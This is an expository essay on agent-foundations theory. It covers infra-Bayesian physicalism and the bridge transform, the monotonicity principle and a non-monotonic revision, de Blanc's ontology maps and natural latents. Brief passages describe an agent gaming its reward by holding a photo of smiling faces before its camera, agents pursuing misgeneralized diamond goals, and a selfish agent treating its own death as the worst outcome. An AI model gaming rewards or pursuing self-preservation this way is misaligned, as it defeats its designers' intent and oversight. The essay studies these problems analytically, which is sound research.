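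This reply doesn't show that averaging always fails. A better mixture would include a hypothesis that gives the even bits a chance of 0.9 and the odd bits a chance of 0.5, which would beat both A and B. Rescaled Solomonoff induction can learn every computable, deterministic partial law. In one of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the chance of a reward could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for one action and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second action, and they note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would too. The Bayesian agents that did worse had started out certain of one extreme case.

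Averaging is less reliable when the open part of the world responds to the agent, as other agents do, or is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to predict. The mixture may then lack a suitable combination, and a small agent can't store enough hypotheses to make one likely. A partial law needs no hypothesis about the open part, but the agent gives up whatever it could have gained by predicting that part.

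## Can an agent tell which physical laws are running its own computation?

An agent that uses a partial law doesn't have to describe the whole world, but it still has to recognise itself in the part it describes. The most developed formal theory of how an agent could do this is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021 and Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism. In this theory, the agent knows its own source code, as the recursion theorem allows, and looks for places where each candidate world would run that code.

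### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

The theory starts with a finite list of programs, each of which outputs, say, 0 or 1. A computational universe is one possible combination of all their outputs, so three programs give eight computational universes. The set of all computational universes is Γ. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. The theory also assigns an imaginary output to each program that never stops. Kosoy explains in Filan's interview that this does no harm, because the agent will never have any evidence about that output.

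Each hypothesis also has its own set Φ of physical states, where a state is a complete history of the world. One hypothesis may describe the world as a row of cells and another as quantum fields, and nothing in the first has to correspond to anything in the second.

The hypothesis, Θ, is a credal set over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. It has to cover both because each is evidence about the other. Someone who has just started a long calculation doesn't know the result or what the screen will show, but does know that the two will match. Kosoy calls this connection entanglement, though it is unrelated to quantum entanglement. For technical reasons, the set also contains assignments whose probabilities add up to less than 1. If it contains one assignment, it also contains every assignment that never gives a higher probability.

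### The bridge transform

According to Kosoy, a physical world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform makes this condition precise.

It adds a third item to each pair, a set α of computational universes that the physical world doesn't distinguish between. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. If some members give 0 and others give 1, nothing in the world depends on the output, so the world doesn't run the program.

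Let θ assign probabilities to triples (y, α, x), where y is the computational universe and x is the physical state. Then θ belongs to the transform Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any rule s that replaces each computational universe by another (or by itself). Replace y by s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) isn't a member of α, and then ignore α. The result must be in Θ.

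The second condition means that if α leaves an output open, the hypothesis has to allow the physical state to occur with either output.

The smallest case has one program with a one-bit output and a one-bit world. Suppose first that the world's bit always copies the output, and that the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The hypothesis then allows the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) with any probabilities. The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) would mean that the world is in state 0 without running the program. This triple fails because replacing output 0 by 1 gives the pair (1, 0), which the hypothesis forbids. The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes because the same replacement now produces an output outside α, which condition 2 deletes, so the world runs the program.

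Now suppose the world's bit is 0 whatever the program outputs. The hypothesis allows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) passes, which means the world may not be running the program. But (0, {0}, 0), in which the world is running it, also passes. The transform can never rule out that a program is running, which causes a problem later.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. Equivalently, the bit copies the output with probability 0.7, and otherwise ignores it and is 1 with probability 2/3. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such a case the probability that the program isn't running is at most the overlap of the two distributions, here 0.3, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.7.

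### Why one probability distribution isn't enough

If we replace the Knightian uncertainty with an ordinary probability, the transform stops working. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2 and is sure that the world's bit is 0 either way, so the bit doesn't depend on the program. To represent the world as not running the program, θ would have to put all its probability on triples with α = {0, 1}. Replacing output 1 with output 0 then gives output 0 a probability of 1, but the hypothesis gives it only 1/2, so θ fails. The only assignments with a total probability of 1 that pass are those in which the world runs the program. The same thing happens with any program, so every world seems to be running every program.

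Using a single probability distribution also leads the agent to choose badly. To consider what would happen if a program had a certain output, the agent keeps only the members of its set that give every other output zero probability. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that it will raise its right arm, and considers raising the left. A single distribution leaves at most 10 per cent of the probability for raising the left, so a loss of 50 counts as at most 5. The agent would therefore favour the action it thought least likely. If it has Knightian uncertainty about its own action, each action can have a probability of 1 in some member of the set, and the loss counts in full.

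This also offers a new answer to what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently. The hypothesis already covers the physical states that go with each output of the agent's code, so the agent doesn't have to imagine a broken law or a different past.

### Comparing laws about different things

An agent that is unsure of the laws has to combine several hypotheses, and it matters whether it does this before or after checking if the world runs a given program. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two laws, one under which a bit in the world copies the program's output and one under which the bit reverses it. The world runs the program under both laws. But if the agent averages the laws first, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the program outputs, so the program may seem not to be running.

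Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, drop its physical states, and only then average:

$$B=\sum_i \zeta_i\ \mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

Here ζᵢ is the prior probability of hypothesis Θᵢ, and pr indicates that the physical states have been removed, leaving only information about computations. The agent can therefore compare two laws that have no basic entity in common by comparing which programs run under each, without having to translate cells into fields.

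The prior should favour simple hypotheses, but the 2021 paper doesn't define such a prior. Kosoy suggests adapting Solomonoff's construction to programs that consult an oracle, with Knightian uncertainty about the oracle's answers.

### Finding one's own source code

An agent's source code takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. The code applied to a particular history is therefore also a program, and the bridge transform can determine whether a world runs it. In Filan's interview, Kosoy gives the example of checking whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent considers what the world would be like under the hypothesis if its code responded to a red room by raising the left hand, or instead by raising the right. The hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if and only if the two resulting worlds differ.

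This replaces a bridge hypothesis without describing anyone's sensors. Kosoy's example of an AI with a towel over its camera shows the difference. An agent that states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations can easily describe the event "all pixels are black", so it needs only a few extra bits to say that physics is normal until that happens and that the strength of electromagnetism then changes. If it needs ten, the agent gives this hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of normal physics, which is far too much. In the language of physics, a camera is an enormously complicated arrangement of matter, so a law that made an exception for it would be very long. Kosoy and Appel estimate that, for a physicalist agent, the exception adds about as many bits as the agent's own source code contains.

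Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI may need a great deal of data to learn to reason in this way, even though its prior dominates every computable prior. Translating a physicalist prior into AIXI's terms means writing out the agent's source code, and if the code is a million bits long, AIXI gives the translation a weight of about 2^−1,000,000. Conversely, a physicalist agent gives very little weight to the hypothesis that it stands outside the physical world.

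The bridge transform also partly answers the problem of the rock that, under a contrived encoding, runs every program. If, under a hypothesis, the rock would be in the same state whatever a program's output was, the rock doesn't run that program, however someone chooses to read its atoms. But a critic can ask where this information comes from. Filan asks Kosoy how much of the entanglement someone has to specify, and she answers that the prior should include every kind of entanglement, including none, and that evidence should narrow them down. Some of the information in a bridge hypothesis may therefore reappear as entanglement. A hypothesis no longer has to include a description of the agent's camera, but nobody has calculated how many bits a realistic hypothesis would take.

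An agent with this theory can reject laws that don't run its code on the inputs it has received. It can conclude less about laws that do. Filan describes a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical world, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agrees that the two are equivalent under the agent's goals, which depend only on which computations run and not on what carries them out. The agent may still consider one world more probable if that world's laws are simpler.

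### Copies and origins

UDASSA and the xerographic distribution both have to divide probability among copies of an observer. Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't count copies, since a world either runs the code on a given input or doesn't. Kosoy argues that counting makes no sense in general. Two servers that run the same program in separate rooms look like two copies, and presumably still do if we put them in the same room. But it's unclear how many copies there are in one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or in one with thicker wires.

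A world can, however, run the code on different inputs, such as a red room and a green one, or even on every possible input, as a universe full of Boltzmann brains might. Assuming that it lives in a world that runs every input doesn't help the agent predict what it will see. The assumption usually has little effect on the agent's decisions either, because everything happens in such a world whatever the agent does, so the agent can ignore this possibility without refuting it.

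A world that never runs the agent's code has no influence on the agent's choices. The agent can therefore favour a theory because it explains how the agent came to exist, as evolution does for people. AIXI can't do this, because its hypotheses describe only what happens to an agent that already exists.

### Choosing a policy

The agent judges outcomes by a loss L(y, α), which depends on the outputs of computations and on which of them the world runs. The loss can't depend directly on physical states, because these differ from one hypothesis to the next. The agent then compares whole policies, as in updateless decision theory:

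$$V(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in B_\pi}\ \sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

B_π contains the members of B that are consistent with the agent's code following policy π. Since L is a loss, the maximum is the worst case, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest V.

For consistency, Kosoy and Appel require the code to follow the policy only on histories whose earlier stages the world also runs and whose remembered actions the code would have chosen. If a world runs the code on a history of three observations but never on the first one or two, the agent treats the result as an outside event. Otherwise, the agent would hold itself responsible for what its code does when someone runs it on an invented history, with memories of things that never happened, and it couldn't trust its memory or learn anything. The agent makes a similar exception for histories in which its computer gave wrong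 results.

This continuity is logical rather than physical. Someone who wakes from an anaesthetic still has a continuous history, because the interruption adds nothing to the sequence of observations. The earlier stages can also run anywhere in the world. In a universe large enough to contain every possible Boltzmann brain, all the stages of a false history therefore occur somewhere, so the condition no longer excludes that history. The agent must then rely on the fact that such a universe hardly affects its decisions.

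Soares had asked how to score an algorithm that is part of the world. Kosoy and Appel propose a measure:

$$g(G)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[V(\pi)\le V(G^*)\big]$$

G is the agent's code, G* is the policy it actually follows, and ξ is some standard way of choosing policies at random. If one in a thousand policies drawn from ξ does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores about 10 bits. The score is not expected to have a maximum, so there is no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI.

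The theory agrees with the ordinary one where the ordinary one applies. If a hypothesis has a Cartesian boundary, and the agent's computer isn't used to simulate the agent itself, a selfish agent's loss is provably the same in both theories.

### The monotonicity principle

Suppose the agent can press a button that starts a program P on a computer and displays its output. If it doesn't press the button, the screen stays blank. Under the bridge transform, the world must run P if the agent presses the button, and may still run P if it doesn't, because the transform can never establish that a program isn't running.

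| Action | Does the world run P? | Worst loss if P running is good | Worst loss if P running is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Don't press | perhaps | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants P to run will press the button, but an agent that wants P *not* to run is indifferent, because in the worst case P is running anyway. Whatever its loss function, the agent acts as if running more computations could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

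Under the theory, a description of the world in terms of tennis balls may leave out computations that a description in terms of atoms would reveal. The agent can never be sure that it has the most detailed description, so it can never rule out a hidden computation. In Filan's interview, Kosoy gives the example that something below the level of quantum fields might encode large numbers of suffering people.

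This has the strange consequence that the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and adding another world, cut off from ours, can never be bad. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never a disadvantage. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition of selfishness, only the best-off copy counts, so if one copy has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 9, the total loss is 2. If a copy's life ends early, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, much as Wyeth and Hutter's agent does when it treats missing probability as ignorance.

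Such an agent won't drop an anvil on its own hardware. But people can easily imagine lives worse than death and worlds that it would be better not to create, so a principle that forbids these preferences seems to be a fault in the theory rather than a discovery about value. The button case strengthens this objection. Someone who fears that P may already be running somewhere still has a reason not to start it, because P may not be running yet, and the worst-case rule gives that possibility no weight.

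In 2021 Kosoy and Appel offered four possible explanations, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and they took centuries to stop regarding their own minds as special.
- Something is wrong with the theory.
- Nobody has died before, so an agent can't be certain what death is like. Someone who prefers death to a terrible life may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
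- The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She and Appel argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that used this theory and adopted a user's preferences would go wrong when choosing between the end of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds and ignore the terrible ones as long as one was good. It would normally have no reason to create several worlds, but it might do so as a compromise between users, making one for each.

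### A version without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which Ogren published in April of that year, removes the principle by changing what counts as a hypothesis. The old theory in effect accepted only those beliefs about computations that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. The new one accepts a set Θ of probability assignments over pairs (y, α) if y is always a member of α and

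$$\chi\,(s\times \mathrm{id})_*\,\Theta\subseteq\Theta\qquad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The expression on the left is the operation from the bridge transform's second condition. It replaces y with s(y), then deletes the pairs in which s(y) isn't in α. A hypothesis in which the physical world leaves an output open must therefore allow each of the open possibilities to be correct. For example, an agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world computes 7 × 9. This condition allows hypotheses in which a program isn't running.

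Kosoy, who has outlined the same construction, reads the condition as two requirements. If one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too. If two programs are logically equivalent, the world must run both or neither.

To get such hypotheses from physics, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* keeps the old transform, now called liberal, and adds a conservative one. The conservative transform takes the members of Br(Θ) whose sets α are as large as possible, which are those where the world runs as little as the hypothesis allows. It then adds whatever the new condition requires, all mixtures, and all smaller assignments. This effectively assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis requires it to be.

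| World | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The bit copies the program's output | running | running |
| The bit is always 0 | perhaps running | not running |
| The bit is always 0, but a second bit copies the output | running | running |

An agent that doesn't want P to run will now leave the button alone, because the screen stays blank and nothing else in the hypothesis depends on P. It also has a reason to be careful about how it thinks. To predict how a person would react to something horrible, it can use rough rules to narrow down the answer. It would avoid a simulation detailed enough to settle it exactly, since that would amount to running the experience.

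Much of the old theory still holds. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces an acceptable hypothesis and leaves acceptable hypotheses unchanged, so it can produce every acceptable hypothesis. Mixtures of acceptable hypotheses are also acceptable. The loss is still a function of y and α, so any two agents have the same kind of loss function, whatever their sensors and motors.

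The last two rows of the table show what the agent gives up. Suppose it starts with the description in the second row and later discovers the second bit. With the liberal transform, "perhaps running" becomes "running", so the more detailed description only makes the agent's beliefs more precise. With the conservative transform, "not running" becomes "running", so the agent's earlier belief was wrong. Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the largest sets in 2021, but they called it an easy way out and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks the old principle reflected something true about learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

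That seems a reasonable tradeoff. Scientists also assume there is no hidden machinery until they have a reason to suspect it, and they sometimes have to withdraw that assumption.

### Can it handle quantum theory?

The examples so far have definite physical states, but quantum theory doesn't obviously provide any. It gives probabilities for the results of measurements, and many pairs of measurements, such as those of an electron's spin along two perpendicular directions, can't be made at the same time. Kosoy treats this as a test of her own theory, because the long dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics seems closely related to naturalized induction.

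In Filan's interview, she proposes that the universe carries out every measurement. The Born rule, the usual rule of quantum theory, fixes the probabilities of each measurement's results separately. The hypothesis places no constraint on how the results of different measurements are related, which makes the Knightian uncertainty about that relation complete. For example, an electron's spin can be equally likely to be up or down along each of two directions. The credal set then contains every joint distribution that gives up and down a probability of one half along each direction, including one in which the two results always agree and one in which they never do.

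Kosoy believes that applying the bridge transform to this hypothesis gives the usual predictions of quantum mechanics. In 2022 she described the work as very preliminary and said she had only sketched the proof, except in some simple special cases. If the proof is correct, an agent could adopt quantum theory as a law about the world without first deciding which observer's measurements count.

### Learning when the world has traps

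Kosoy and Appel did not prove any guarantees about learning in 2021, but in the interview Kosoy describes the kind she had in mind. If an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in while losing almost nothing, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a calculation that the agent can run without any loss.

Kosoy concludes that an agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because real experiments can be traps, and has proposed a more modest goal. The agent keeps a fixed prior about the physical world and learns mathematics, including what that prior implies for each plan. A calculation can't destroy the agent if we ignore its side effects, and with enough computing power the agent can find the result of any program that stops.

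The proposed agent consists of a simulator, a learner and a controller. The learner chooses programs for the simulator to run, analyzes the results and then writes a program for the controller. The controller runs that program and interacts with the outside world. The learner might, for instance, simulate many possible worlds drawn from the prior and look for a plan that works in most of them. Under Kosoy's criterion, the agent succeeds if its average loss approaches that of the best available policy as training time grows. The permitted shortfall is proportional to the probability that the agent exists, so the agent can't meet the criterion just by being unlikely to exist.

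The learner has to choose its simulations at random. Suppose it wants to know whether a plan works in a million different cases and tries only the first 20. In the worst case, the plan works in exactly those 20 and nowhere else. If the plan fails in half the cases and the learner picks 20 at random, the chance that all of them succeed is about one in a million. But when a world runs a very large number of copies of the agent, even a one-in-a-million accident will probably happen to some of them, and a worst-case rule would count it. Kosoy therefore loosens the criterion so that the agent can be evaluated by the loss of a slightly different policy, plus a penalty for the difference.

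This defines what learning should mean but doesn't show that an efficient algorithm exists. It also sets aside the physical effects of the learner's calculations. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent destroys its prizes if it computes too fast, and it could meet the criterion and still overheat during training. If the agent's prior greatly underestimates the probability of a law under which some action is deadly, more mathematics won't correct that error.

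### What two agents could agree on

How much computation such an agent needs depends on its prior, as it does for AIXI. Kosoy says in Filan's interview that a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior would make the agent computable but require an extreme amount of computation, and that much simpler priors may allow efficient algorithms. At the time, she had only preliminary results for infra-Bayesian agents in general. The 2021 theory also assumes finitely many programs, finitely many physical states and a fixed time limit. Kosoy has since worked on allowing infinitely many programs, which required more mathematical structure than she had expected.

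Whether the world runs a given program may also not be an objective fact. If a hypothesis specifies that a program outputs 1, the bridge transform always counts the program as running, because α can't contain a universe where the output is 0. Two agents in the same world could then disagree about which programs it runs just because one of them knows more mathematics.

Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned a mathematical fact is part of the world, so the world contains a record of that fact. A second agent that knows the first is rational, and knows what it has learned, should accept that this record exists. The two would then agree. But this argument is informal and assumes that the agents know a lot about each other. Kosoy and Appel list a formal agreement theorem as an open problem.

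## What happens to an agent's goals when it replaces its physics?

Soares considers an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. In diamond, each carbon atom has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the agent's score is the number of such atoms, added up over time. A programmer could write this down for an agent that models the world as atoms. But if the agent then finds that a model based on quantum fields, or on some theory nobody has thought of yet, predicts its observations better, the new model may contain no list of atoms to count.

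An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding a goal's terms in a new model. An accurate quantum model should contain something that corresponds to atoms, much as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water, but Soares expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the same example, separates two kinds of ignorance. The programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and they may not know how the agent's model represents it. The second kind would remain even if physics were complete. A program on AIXI's list predicts what the camera will record, but nothing in the program marks which of its numbers describe diamonds. The article predicts that the second kind will cause trouble first, because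 an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

A goal about observations, such as AIXI's, avoids the problem because the possible observations stay the same when the theory changes. Soares objects that an agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video feed could get its reward by keeping a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. An agent rewarded for seeing diamonds could do the same with a picture of diamonds.

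### An agent that still wants the old atoms

Arbital describes a version of AIXI that considers only worlds made of classical atoms, so it can count diamonds in every hypothesis. After enough quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this computer.

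Adding quantum worlds to the list doesn't help if the goal still counts only the old kind of atom. Suppose the agent gives quantum fields a probability of 99.9999 per cent and the atomic computer the remaining one in a million. One plan would make a million tonnes of what we call diamond if the quantum theory is true, and nothing otherwise. Another would make one gram of diamond in the world outside the computer, if that world exists. The first plan scores zero either way. The agent chooses the second because its expected score is a millionth of a gram. As Arbital points out, an agent that gives all quantum worlds the same value acts just like one that gives them zero probability.

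### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At every step the agent takes an action x, the state changes with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ, and the new state produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a matrix A. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

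The method looks for two maps. One, φ, turns each new state into probabilities for the old states. The other, ψ, turns each old state into probabilities for the new ones. (De Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, although it needn't be an exact inverse.) The maps should allow each model to do the other's work:

$$\psi\,T_0^x\,\varphi\approx T_1^x,\qquad \varphi\,T_1^x\,\psi\approx T_0^x,\qquad A_0\,\varphi\approx A_1,\qquad A_1\,\psi\approx A_0$$

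The first condition means that if we translate a new state into old terms, apply the old law and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new law predicts. The last two mean that a state and its translation should produce similar readings. (The formula displayed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes inconsistent. The version here follows the paper's text.) De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, adds up the divergences for every action and state, and chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states r that it maps to:

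$$U_1(s)=\sum_r \varphi(r\mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

Suppose a machine draws an atom at random from a tank at every step. In the agent's old model, the atom is carbon or oxygen with equal probability, a sensor shows which, and carbon is worth 1 point. In the new model, half the carbon atoms are carbon-12 and half are carbon-14, which has two more neutrons. The sensor responds to chemical behaviour, so it shows "carbon" for both. Let ψ split the old model's carbon evenly between the two isotopes, and let φ map oxygen to oxygen and carbon-12 to carbon. We still have to choose where φ sends carbon-14.

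| Carbon-14 maps to | Total divergence | Value of carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|
| carbon | 0 bits | 1 |
| carbon or oxygen, half each | 1.1 bits | 0.5 |
| oxygen | infinite | 0 |

In the second row, the translated model predicts the reading "carbon" only half the time when the atom is carbon-14, which accounts for 1 bit. The other 0.1 bits come from carbon now seeming slightly too rare among the draws. The method therefore selects the first row, and carbon-14 counts fully as carbon.

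That is a reasonable answer, but the designers might have wanted diamonds that aren't radioactive. Arbital uses carbon-14 to argue that translating a goal can settle a question of value. It compares this to deciding how much chimpanzees matter once we describe minds by their parts, some of which chimpanzees share with us. De Blanc's criterion can account for radioactivity only if radioactivity affects how states change or what the sensors show.

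De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four locations, then learns that it has five. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A computer search improved random maps step by step, and the best map from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new central location almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end kept its value of 1, and every other location had a value of 0. If the four old locations had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, the same map would have made the five new ones worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

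### When the maps give the wrong answer

The method can also give an arbitrary answer. Suppose an agent believes that it is in one of two rooms, that its only action takes it to the other room, and that its sensor shows the same thing in both. It values being in the left room. Its new physics also has two rooms with exactly this structure.

Matching left with left and matching left with right both give a total divergence of zero. A map that sends each room to both old rooms with equal probability would reflect the agent's ignorance, but its total divergence is 4 bits, because each of the four predictions about the next room gives the correct room a probability of only one half. The method therefore returns one of the two definite maps, and which one depends on where the search starts. A better search could not solve this, because de Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure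 of the models, not on the names of their states.

Another problem with averaging is that no new state can be worth more than the best old one, because an average is never higher than the highest value in it. Suppose an agent gets one point for each diamond on a shelf that it thinks can hold three, and then learns that the shelf can hold nine. However it maps new states to old ones, it will value nine diamonds at three points at most, whereas a person would count them and give nine.

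In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader asks why the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. This measure produces the infinite entry in the table because it gives an infinite penalty to a translation that rules out something possible under the model. Another reader thinks that looking for an algorithm is premature because choosing an ontology raises so many philosophical questions. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change.

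A commenter on Arbital's article thinks the whole difficulty comes from writing the goal into one model of the world. An agent that had learned what "diamond" means from its observations could relearn the word in the same way under a new theory. This seems right for ordinary diamonds, though examples that everyone agrees on may not settle a case like carbon-14. Arbital suggests asking the programmers about unclear cases, but notes that the agent may also need to translate "programmer" into the new theory. Relearning a word also requires the new theory to contain something the word could refer to.

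### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which it must. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's model can be an old theory and Bob's a new one. Two conditions matter:

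- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets them. We can measure it quite precisely from any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about how the molecules in one portion move by observing those in a distant portion.

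Suppose Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that it is natural if and only if it is a function of every latent Bob could use that also satisfies mediation.

Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice's latent can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. This condition is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, seeing it again adds no information about X₂. He could equally use X₂. Bob's latent is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's only if hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

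For example, suppose you break a stone in two, and a test on either piece always shows whether the stone was diamond or glass. A later theory may describe the pieces as quantum fields or something stranger. If it makes the same predictions about them and explains everything they have in common, it must contain something that determines whether the stone was diamond, and the agent's goal can refer to that. "Diamond or glass" only has to satisfy redundancy here. To be natural, it would also have to include every other property the pieces share, such as their colour.

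The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine tossing a coin 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then doing the same again. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two majorities usually agree, and someone who has seen only the second 1,000 tosses has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

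### What the theorem leaves out

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation alone and the two observations are independent once we know its value. If X₁ and X₂ are single tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the bias explains why they tend to agree, but it can't be calculated from either toss alone.

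Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't show how to find it, and the translation may be extremely complicated. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also doesn't settle cases that the shared observations leave out. If nobody has tested a stone made of carbon-14, agreement about other stones doesn't determine whether that stone counts as diamond.

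A more serious limit is that the theorem requires the old and new theories to agree about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about other observations. Scientists usually adopt a new theory because it makes different predictions. The post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that near agreement isn't always enough. In its example, someone sends a million random bits down a line. Under the old theory, the output almost certainly copies the input, while under the new theory the two are almost certainly unrelated. Each theory assigns the other's account a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits.

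In the old theory, the million-bit message is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. In the new theory, a latent with no content is equally good, so a goal about the message that both ends of the line share has nothing to refer to. One commenter replies that 50 bits of evidence is enough to overturn a theory, so concepts should sometimes change this much. That is sensible for the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't determine what the agent should want next.

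The post suggests a partial repair, which is to construct another latent for each theory by a method called resampling. The two theories still give different predictions for the values of these latents, but their predictions about the line given each value differ by no more than about 100 bits. The general bound that the post proves for this construction weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

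### Valuing computations instead of things

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, including the version in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, agents value computations. A computation has the same description whether the world consists of atoms or fields, so an agent can keep its goal when it changes its theory of physics.

Kosoy and Appel suggested in 2021 how such an agent could value diamonds. Someone chooses a theory that clearly defines diamond, such as a theory of chemistry, and writes a program that calculates how matter behaves under that theory. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the world runs the program's calculations for that history. The theory doesn't have to determine every event, but Kosoy and Appel didn't know at the time how to handle a theory that involves chance. They also pointed out that two definitions of diamond might agree in our universe but differ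 in another, so someone still has to choose between them.

Unlike de Blanc, they avoided using a map from physical states to diamonds because such a map is much like a bridge hypothesis. As in the example of the towel over the camera, it makes strange exceptions to the laws too easy to describe.

An obvious objection is that some goals concern physical things as such. Suppose an agent can either make a gram of diamond or simulate a kilogram in enough detail to carry out all the calculations in the definition. By that definition the simulation is worth more, but it would be useless to someone who wanted diamonds for a drill. In practice the agent might make real diamonds anyway, because simulating every atom of a stone probably takes far more material than the stone contains. If simulation took very little material, the agent might choose it instead, but the person with the drill would still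 want a real diamond.

Valuing computations is more plausible when the goal concerns people, since a person's thoughts and feelings may well consist in what their brain computes. It is less plausible when the goal is to preserve a particular forest or painting. A stricter definition, under which a diamond counts only if it cuts rock in a working drill, would not exclude simulated diamonds. The agent's rewards would still depend only on computations, so a simulation that included the drill and the rock would count too.
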